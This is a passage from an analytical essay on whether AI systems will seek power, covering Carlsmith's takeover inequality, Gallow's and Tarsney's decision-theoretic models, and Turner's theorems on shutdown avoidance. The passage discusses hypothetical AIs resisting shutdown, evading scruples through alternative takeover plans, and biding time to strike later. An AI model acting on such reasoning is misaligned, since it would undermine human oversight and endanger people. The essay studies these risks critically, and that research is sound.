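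An agent for which power is useful may still not try to take it, and one reason is that its goals may be modest. Carlsmith recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which people ask an AI to make at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, so *N* is 0.999. If people would respond to a failed takeover by destroying the paperclip, then even a 99% chance of success is too low to make trying worthwhile. Carlsmith considers the example silly, and thinks its silliness shows how small Bostrom assumed the downsides of a takeover would be for the AI.

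An agent may also have a good alternative to taking power. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make a paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip more certain, but it would require a month away from home, so staying home is clearly the better choice.

*T* depends on which kind of takeover is available. If you could conquer a peaceful, flourishing kingdom only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, *T* would be the value you place on ruling the resulting wasteland, not the intact kingdom. An AI that needs allies with different goals will also have to share what it gains with them, which lowers *T*.

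Finally, the agent may have scruples. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that the most useful scruples concern the act itself. An agent with such a scruple against lying refrains from any act that involves a lie, even if it predicts that refraining will cause it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it has no reason to seek power to prevent lying.

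### When taking over costs almost nothing

Carlsmith uses his framework to explain why Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, could infer so quickly from the usefulness of power that an AI would try to take over. They mostly had in mind a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Its chance of success, *p*, would be close to 1, so it could ignore the consequences of failure. With so many routes, it could probably find one that its scruples did not rule out, so *c* would be close to 0. The inequality then reduces to *T* > *N*, which means that even a slight benefit from being in charge would be enough for the AI to try to take over.

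An AI's scruples may rule out one plan for taking power but not another, which writers on AI safety call the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Suppose an AI with *N* = 0.3 has two such plans. One is 95% likely to succeed but involves lying, to which the AI has an aversion of 0.8. The other is 60% likely to succeed and involves nothing the AI objects to. The first plan is worth 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, which is less than *N*, so the AI rejects it. The second is worth 0.6, which is more than *N*, so the AI carries it out. Preventing an attempt requires the inequality to fail for every plan the AI considers.

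Carlsmith points out that this argument applies about equally well to an AI with perfect long-term values, which could promote those values better if it ruled the world. The argument depends far more on the AI's abilities than on its goals, and he suspects that many people who dismiss the risk of takeover do so because they doubt that any AI will be so powerful. This fits Tarsney's point about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power.

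If an AI is less powerful than this, its scruples and the consequences of failure matter again. In the discussion below his 2024 essay, Carlsmith says he knows of no very clean argument for expecting such AIs to seek power in problematic ways. But he thinks it would be a mistake to ignore them, because they may do much of the work of making later, more powerful systems safe.

### Will deployed systems meet the conditions?

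The full premise is that an AI will try to take power if it meets the conditions on agency and goals and has some plan for taking power that satisfies the inequality. This version easily passes the plausibility test, because it is close to the claim that an agent will do what it most prefers. By itself it fails the sufficiency test, since it would be true even if no AI ever met the conditions. The argument for catastrophe also needs the claim that people will deploy AIs that meet the conditions for a kind of power great enough to threaten humanity. It needs a premise about success too, because *p* is only the AI's own estimate.

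#### Agency and goals

Carlsmith expects AIs to meet the conditions on agency and goals, or something close to them, by default. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions. Companies want AIs that can run a business or a scientific experiment, and such an AI has to make plans, stick to them and care about the results.

He is less sure that AIs will care about the distant future. Many tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about outcomes without any time limit. But helping a company grow over five years requires a fairly long view. Developers might also create longer-term goals by accident, for example if an AI told to be harmless took that to include minimising harm in the distant future.

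Carlsmith suggests that an AI might pursue a long-term outcome only because someone has instructed it to. Copies of the same AI that were given different instructions would not share that goal. Developers who got an AI to follow instructions this well might also have got it to follow instructions to act safely.

#### Ambition

Whether AIs will meet the incentive condition is much more disputed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI will have many complicated preferences and that at least one of them is likely to be open-ended, like the goal of calculating pi.

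Carlsmith replies that Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer a strong argument for expecting so many different preferences. An AI might end up caring only about some strange version of the reward it received in training. More importantly, he argues that an open-ended preference gives an AI some reason to take over the world, but its scruples and its fear of failure may outweigh it. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have practically no downside for the AI. This is a fair objection to predictions about AIs of intermediate ability. It is much less reassuring about an AI that really could take over with almost no downside.

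#### The best alternative

People also disagree about the value of *N* for a misaligned AI. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from the view that it is very low at present. If an AI that wanted paperclips began to make them openly, people would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by rebelling. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay also put the value of a misaligned AI's best peaceful option close to zero, arguing that its values would hardly overlap with ours. He added that an AI whose best option looked peaceful might be using the time to improve its position. If so, part of *N* would be the prospect of a better attempt later, so a high *N* would not be a sign of safety.

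Another commenter in the same discussion quotes Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI could get very rich by trading legally and then buy all the paperclips it wanted. Conquest, he argues, would take more resources, and other AIs would have reasons to resist it. Someone replied that this amounts to denying that a takeover would be easy. The defender of Barnett's position answered that the benefit of taking over, compared with compromise, might shrink as takeover became easier, so even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile.

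Barnett's lawful route depends on AIs being able to own property and sell their labour, which he expects them to do once they have legal personhood. The Forethought paper describes what would happen to a misaligned AI without these rights. Both views could therefore be right in different circumstances, and the value of *N* depends partly on what people decide to offer AIs.

#### Scruples

Developers can try to raise *c* by training AIs to reject rogue actions. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are the right approach and expects safe AIs to need scruples of limited strength. That strength is hard to get right, because a large enough gain will outweigh a weak scruple, while too strong a scruple will make the AI too cautious to be of much use. An AI that runs a company, for example, has to seek some kinds of power on the company's behalf. An AI might also get around a rule against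 killing by building another system that kills for it.

Carlsmith is nonetheless moderately optimistic, because a scruple does not have to match the human concept exactly. Two honest people may disagree about what counts as a lie in a bizarre case and still be trustworthy in the cases that come up. He expects such small differences to matter much less in an AI that has to refuse to take over the world than in one that has to shape the whole future according to its values. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such scruples in AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motivations.

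#### The chance of success

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over the world by itself if AI capabilities grow extremely fast. But he does not think this is obvious, partly because people could use slightly weaker AIs to defend themselves.

He is more confident that we are on course for a broader danger, a "global vulnerability condition". In this condition, humanity keeps its power only because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, or because AIs with a substantial chance of taking power choose not to try. But he warns against assuming that an AI will take every chance it gets to seize power. Ordinary training might produce AIs that are uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world if pursuing it would require a lot of lying, stealing and murder.

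An AI's choice can also change while its goals and scruples stay the same. If it needs *p* to be above 0.7, it will not try to take power while *p* is 0.1, but it may try once it becomes capable enough to raise *p* above 0.7.

#### Giving AIs something to lose

Developers can also try to keep the inequality from holding by making cooperation more attractive to an AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended desires when doing so takes few resources. It treats this as a fallback in case developers fail to prevent those desires.

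*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AIs for their work and training them to value each additional dollar less than the one before. Without that training, payment could be ruinously expensive. If an AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. The paper contrasts this with an AI for which wealth of *w* dollars has the value

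*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This value never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than a few hundred dollars. A 50% chance of taking over is therefore worth about 0.5. Suppose that people offer the AI $394 to cooperate, and that it puts the chance of their actually paying at only 51%. Cooperation is then worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001

which is just enough. Spread over time, the payment comes to about ten cents a day.

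This calculation assumes that developers can train an AI to have roughly these attitudes to risk even if they fail to give it the goals they want. The paper is cautiously optimistic about this, because many different degrees of risk aversion would be enough. But people can make such a deal only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that was 99.9% sure it could take over would have to be even surer that people would keep their promise.

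## Testing the premise with decision theory

Whether an agent would benefit from trying to take power depends on how much it values success, failure and its best alternative. Nobody knows these values for AI systems that don't exist yet, but we can still analyse their choices using decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. We assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which means that it scores every outcome, weights the scores by the outcomes' probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. We then draw the scores at random, to represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, and work out which choices become more likely.

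Suppose there are three possible outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent can either commit to *c* now or take a second option, which lets it choose between *a* and *b* later. It commits to *c* only if *c* is its favourite, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so it takes the second option two times in three. If that option left nine outcomes open instead of two, the agent would take it nine times in ten.

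This calculation doesn't tell us how much the agent would give up to keep its options open. Suppose that doing so costs it *k* units of utility. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the agent pays is

2/3 − *k* + *k*³/3

which is about 57% when *k* is 0.1, 47% when *k* is 0.2 and 21% when *k* is 0.5. Most random agents therefore refuse to pay a fifth of the distance between the worst possible score and the best.

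### Gallow's random agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies the method to an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia would have desires and that, without careful design, those desires would be as if drawn at random, though he considers both assumptions open to doubt.

Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for Sia to have. The second, which Gallow's theorems test, is that it would probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. Thorstad draws a similar distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.

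He points out that the claim that power is valuable can be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, then it is valuable to have, but so is anything useful without a downside, even something as minor as free birthday candles. If "power" means having more options, the claim is less certain, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent an agent that has more of them than they do.

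Some defenders answer that pursuing power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about Sia's desires that the orthogonality thesis does not justify. He is right about costs such as scruples and time that Sia would rather spend on something else. His reply works less well for the risk of failure, which can fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

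In his model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and each world *W* has a number *D*(*W*) for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum, over all worlds, of

*D*(*W*) × P(*W* if Sia does *A*)

The numbers are random in the sense that Sia's expected satisfaction is the same for every world, its actual satisfaction with a world is as likely to be above the expected level by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another.

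Gallow also has to decide how much detail a world contains. In a "grand world" decision, a world includes what Sia did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world, as they can in a "small world" decision. He thinks real decisions are grand world decisions. For example, if Sia most wants to calculate pi, the model should allow that Sia would rather not interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms.

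Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with *n* acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act, or 12.5% with four acts. This minimum is not reassuring if one of the four would be a catastrophe, although it halves with each additional act.

### Three biases

Biases appear once Sia has more than two acts to choose from, or makes several choices in a row. When the utilities follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities it gives to each world. An act with a certain result scores 1, an even gamble between two worlds scores about 0.71, and an even gamble among four scores 0.5. Gambles average good worlds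 with bad ones, which pulls their expected utility towards the middle. The utility of an act with a certain result is more often extreme, so that act is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest, as in Gallow's illustration, where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Changing its desires leads to one world (new desires and *a*), while keeping them lets it choose the better of two (present desires with *a* or with *b*). If the utilities of these three worlds have the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3, as in the opening example.

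The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, a game might offer ten prizes, one each day, and end when Sia takes one. Sia takes the first prize only if that prize is the best of the ten, so Sia waits nine times in ten. This holds whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day after predicting what it will do later.

Gallow finds support for only one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, preserving desires. He sees no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it would choose once it was smarter. And if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay that.

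To show that wanting more choices differs from wanting to survive, he has Sia choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so, other things being equal, Sia will probably play. The example separates the two tendencies, but it assumes that Sia makes no further choices after taking the safe option. A real agent that took the safe option would go on making choices for the rest of its existence.

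### From a bias to a catastrophe

Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. One reason is that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

It is also unclear whether the biases favor disempowering people. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to remove them might leave a great deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how they responded. People may threaten Sia's future choices, but other agents also create choices by forcing it to make decisions. Sia may resist a shutdown intended to change its desires, but people may be useful to it in other ways. Each bias would need a further argument to connect it to human disempowerment, so none of them passes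 the sufficiency test alone.

Readers challenged the reasoning when Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comment. One reader expected most random agents to acquire technology and resources early to have more control later. Gallow replied that Sia is biased towards power-seeking plans because there are more of them, but also against them because they leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

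The reader answered that the even odds apply only to single plans. If nine plans out of ten begin with improving technology, Sia will probably start that way even though no plan is more likely than any other. The reader also described a case meant to remove both biases. In it, Sia knows exactly what every action will do, and better technology leaves it with the same number of possible actions but makes each one ten times as large. The reader still expected Sia to want the technology. Whether Sia would want it depends on Gallow's assumption of independence, which two other commenters rejected because similar worlds should have similar value to an agent.

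Comparing two thermostats shows why the independence assumption matters. One has five settings within a single degree, and the other has five spread over twenty degrees. If an agent's liking for each temperature is independent of its liking for the next, both thermostats are equally likely to include its favourite. But if the agent is indifferent between the five close settings, and its liking for the distant ones still varies independently, it prefers the wider range five times in six. Technology and resources often help an agent by extending how far it can change things, so the independence assumption may partly explain the lack of bias towards them.

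### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree, without assuming independence. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, until the agent reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. A position in the tree therefore offers a set of lotteries, and the agent values the position by the best one.

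He places three conditions on the random utilities:

- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. (*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power (2019)* uses the same kind of swap for agents that maximise reward.)
- Regularity: every region of possible utility assignments, however small, has some probability.
- Non-uniformity: there is zero probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

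Tarsney considers an agent with randomly drawn utilities that chooses between two positions, one ranked above the other by some relation, such as "gives more power than". He calls the relation weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets his conditions.

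He then defines power in four ways, all based on the idea that a more powerful agent has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

| Definition | Position X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, with room around them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X meets the inclusion standard after we relabel Y's outcomes | Weak only |
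| Permuted interiority | X meets the interiority standard after we relabel Y's outcomes | Strict |

Relabelling makes sense because, if we don't know what an agent wants, its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it controls. The opening example needs relabelling because the other option doesn't leave *c* open.

Permuted inclusion doesn't always give an advantage. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The extra lottery helps only agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down anyway, so random agents still split evenly between up and down.

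### One pair that can be ranked and one that cannot

Suppose an AI agent can have a large budget or a small one. With the large budget it can give any one of three outcomes an 80% chance, leaving 10% for each of the others. With the small budget the figures are 50% and 25%. Let *M* be the utility of its favourite outcome and *S* the sum of all three utilities. The large budget is worth 0.7*M* + 0.1*S* and the small one 0.25*M* + 0.25*S*, so the difference is

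0.15 × (3*M* − *S*)

This is positive unless the agent likes all three outcomes equally. Every agent with any preference among them therefore takes the large budget, which is absolute convergence.

The agent would also take some risk to get the larger budget. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, the larger budget is worth 0.85 to it and the smaller one 0.625, so it would accept up to a 26% chance that the attempt fails and leaves it with its worst outcome. If failure instead led to a disaster with a utility of −10, it would accept only about a 2% chance of failure.

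Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority cover several traditional instrumental goals. A dead agent has only one lottery, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power can make an agent better at achieving whatever it wants, as in the budget example, though he grants that this is an idealisation. He also concedes that real options can seldom be compared this way, since most choices rule out something an alternative leaves open.

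They don't line up in the following example, which has four outcomes and two kinds of power. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

| The agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
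| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all the agents we might draw are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both cases. He uses such cases to prove that no ranking of every possible position can be both weakly convergent and, wherever it puts one position above another, strictly convergent. Any definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals come from will therefore leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

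This affects the power-seeking premise because real AI systems would often face such trade-offs. An AI content with most futures might care mainly about preventing its own shutdown, while one with a single ambitious project might accept a greater risk of shutdown to get more factories. Both could be called "power-seeking", so we wouldn't be able to predict from that term alone which behavior to expect.

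### Absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears for absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

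In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents. Suppose each can gamble what it has on gaining absolute power, and that failure is worth 0. The hard-to-please agent would give up the veto for any chance of success above 1/3, and the boost for any chance above 1/2. The easy-to-please agent would give up the boost only for a chance above 5/6, and would never gamble the veto. Whether an agent gambles therefore depends partly on what it already has, as in Carlsmith's incentive condition.

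The result matters most for the strong reading of the premise, that AI systems will seek control over humanity. Tarsney's other results concern power over outcomes and imply little about power over people. But an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could bring about outcomes that people were trying to prevent, so it would have power over them too.

As an exception, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from anyone else. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, which is how people would presumably behave if their survival were at stake. Anyone who uses the result to defend the strong reading must still show that some AI system will have a good chance at this much power.

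### How far Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney counts survival as a convergent goal and Gallow does not, but much of this apparent conflict is about scope. Gallow shows that in some decisions a random agent has no bias towards staying alive. But he also finds that such an agent tends to prefer options that leave it more choices later, which implies a bias towards survival in other decisions. For example, suppose an agent can either be switched off at once or stay on and choose among nine further worlds. If the utilities of all ten outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, the agent would stay on nine times in ten.

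The results on resources differ because each analysis describes outcomes differently. In the budget example, the large and small budgets lead to the same three outcomes, so the agent cares only about how likely each outcome is. In a grand-world description, reaching an outcome with a large budget and reaching it with a small one count as different worlds, and Sia might dislike large budgets. If we give the two sets of worlds separate, normally distributed utilities, Sia still chooses the large budget more often than not, but not always.

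Tarsney expects something similar for agents with preferences about their own actions. No goal would then be absolutely convergent, because an agent could be averse enough to any given action to avoid it. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so random agents might still choose power more often on balance. He leaves the full analysis to later work. He and Gallow still disagree about whether resources usually give an agent more control over what happens, which depends on the circumstances.

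Gallow and Tarsney also differ on whether such results are too obvious to matter. Gallow considers it trivial that cost-free power is valuable. Tarsney points out that Gallow's example defines power relative to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority do not. He adds that the results imply something about the risks an agent will run.

Otherwise Gallow and Tarsney mostly answer different questions, so both can be correct. Gallow asks whether convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome and concludes that it does not. Tarsney asks whether power is a convergent goal in any useful sense and concludes that it partly is. Neither calculates how likely a random agent would be to disempower humanity, which would require a model of the actual decision. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions that Sia might face.

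### Two shared assumptions

Both authors assume that agents maximise expected utility. The usual defence is that an agent that doesn't do so can be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off for certain, so training that penalises losses should remove such behaviour. Tarsney adopts the assumption because it is standard, but he is sceptical of this defence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* objects to treating an intelligent agent as a unified optimiser with one overriding goal, since evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function.

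AI systems did not evolve as humans did, so we can't infer from that objection how they are organised. But because of the objection, anyone who applies these theorems to a real system should give evidence that the system's choices fit the model. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* likewise treats the strength of Gallow's two claims as depending on how rational superintelligent agents are, as well as on their likely goals.

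The assumption that an AI's goals are drawn at random is harder to defend. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, compares the problem to drawing a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick the endpoints at random, but 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random. Neither method is more correct than the other, so "random" has no definite meaning until we know what process draws the chord. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith similarly notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so comparing one class of goals with another requires a measure, not just a count.

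The opening example has the same weakness. If a modeller splits *a* into nine slightly different versions and gives them independent utilities, the agent keeps its options open ten times in eleven, even though its situation hasn't changed. Tarsney's symmetry condition doesn't solve this. It allows utilities to be correlated, but it treats every pair of outcomes alike, so it can't represent two versions of *a* resembling each other more than either resembles *c*.

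One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces, and that this distribution is not obviously dangerous. Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis, and invited critics to propose a better one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we assume total ignorance of an AI's goals, but they consider the question still open. Knowing how an AI is trained could raise or lower the estimate. Rewarding agents for completing long projects may make them keener on resources than agents with randomly chosen goals would be, while penalising unauthorised actions may make them less so.

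*The Veto Variable (2026)* tries to avoid the problem by arguing, without assuming a distribution over goals, that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of this effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The agent may have a reason to remove the override but a much stronger reason to leave it alone.

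Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR (2026)* moves toward this by giving trained language models tasks in six categories based on the classic instrumental goals. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent reasoning, with 0.5 as the threshold. This approach examines the results of real training instead of assuming random goals. But it measures what a model writes in answer to a prompt, while the theorems are about what an agent chooses when the choice affects what it can do next.

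## Testing the premise with theorems about reward-maximising agents

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by rewarding it for some results and not for others. The field's best-known theorems about power-seeking are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues. Gallow and Tarsney analyse agents that care about final outcomes, whereas the agents in the reinforcement learning theorems collect rewards repeatedly as they move around an environment, so it matters how far ahead they look.

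### States, actions and rewards

The theorems represent the world as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, like a piece on a game board. In each state it chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes partly by chance. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Each state has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there.

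A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent values later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its full value, so if γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The reward function assigns a reward to each state and represents the agent's final goal.

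### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a reward function *R*, let *V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) be the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it starts in state *s* and follows the best policy for *R*. The average of this value over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is when we don't know its goal. The definition adjusts the average slightly:

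POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely we think each one is. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't control the reward for being there. Multiplying by 1 − γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by γ adjusts for the remaining rewards starting one step later.

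For example, suppose every state has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The total value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1 / 0.9 gives 1. Power is therefore on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

This measure is close to Levinstein and Rushing's goal-agnostic power, because it depends on what an observer expects the agent to want. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. The formula also leaves out other agents, so it measures power over outcomes rather than over humans.

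### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. On the right, the agent can stay in either inner state. On the left, it can stay in one but must leave the other after one step. The shutdown state has no exit, and the agent goes on collecting whatever reward that state has.

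Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent receives one such number for ever, which averages 1/2. In the right room it can settle in the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. The left room's average falls in between, because the agent has to keep alternating if its favourite state is the one it can't stay in.

| Where the agent goes | Power in a state where it can stay (γ = 0.9) | Chance that going there gives the best long-run average reward |
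|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 0.59 | 29% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 47% |

A completely short-sighted agent would have no such preference. It would compare only the three states it could reach in one step, and each would be its favourite a third of the time.

### What the theorems prove

The figures in the table depend on how we draw the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. They compare the rearrangements to voters. One state has at least as many options as another if, after we relabel the states, every useful pattern of future visits available from the second is also available from the first. The two main results are, in close paraphrase:

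- States with more options have more power. At least as many rearrangements give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other one.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, which the agent can't reach in any other way, and that one part contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then at least as many rearrangements favour going to the larger part as favour going to the smaller one.

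The proofs work by swapping rewards. For every reward function that makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces one that makes it best to go right. The reward functions that make left best therefore can't outnumber those that make right best.

A related theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any given state, such an agent does not settle there permanently under most reward functions. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so under most reward functions the agent avoids it. In the game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

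*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result for the two-room example from at least half of the rearrangements to at least three-quarters. Besides shutdown, the example has three states where the agent can stay, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that don't. The paper also extended the theory from optimal agents to a broad class of decision-makers that would choose differently if their goal changed.

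The optimal route can still be the one that leads to less power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to the less powerful state is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most of them.

These theorems therefore prove that, in finite environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open and, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, to avoid shutdown. This version of the premise is about "most possible goals", which is only one reading of how many systems the premise covers. It also doesn't establish how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, because an optimal agent takes the better option however small the advantage. Tarsney adds that such theorems assume that the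 goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards, and assume a lot about the agent's situation.

This version passes the plausibility test within the model because it is a theorem, but it fails the sufficiency test because the model contains no people for the agent to disempower.

Turner and colleagues go further when they discuss the implications, suggesting that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But choosing not to enter a state is different from overcoming someone who is trying to put you there. They also conjecture that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

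### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad objects that this step shifts the premise. An agent that avoids shutdown is harder to stop, but the theorems don't show that it would pursue anything catastrophic. A defender might answer that an agent best protects its options by taking as many resources as possible, so that people can't use them to interfere. Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that other agents also create options. An agent could also seek power in Turner's sense in order to save the whales.

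The objection is correct, and the paper concedes much of it. But the paper's results could still be relevant to an earlier part of Carlsmith's argument. Resisting shutdown can be misaligned power-seeking, so a real tendency to avoid shutdown would support premise 3, even though it would fall far short of disempowering humans.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states, a random agent would go there about 97% of the time, by the same calculation used for the table. This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorems to predict what AI systems will do. If the predictions are right, developers can remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent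 would realise that these states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will choose. The argument about shutdown also relies on counting states.

This is a strong objection to the counting method. A defender can reply that an agent that wants to build houses or win games can't do so while it is switched off or counting sheep. This is a good reason to expect such an agent to avoid both, but the reason depends on what the agent wants, and the theorems add nothing to it.

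Thorstad calls his remaining objection the "motivational inertness" of rearranged values. He gives an agent the following rewards:

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

These are the rewards for shutdown, the start, the left entrance, the two inner states on the left, the right entrance and the two inner states on the right, in that order. The agent prefers to shut down. If we swap the 3 with the last reward, we get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes right. If we swap it with a reward in the left room, we get (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and it goes left. Shutdown is the only choice with the best long-run average reward in about 19% of all possible rearrangements.

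However, the agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. The other 81% matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those rewards. Thorstad argues that a system able to learn values from reasonably good training could not easily have ended up with them, just as he could not easily have ended up wanting to rob the old lady.

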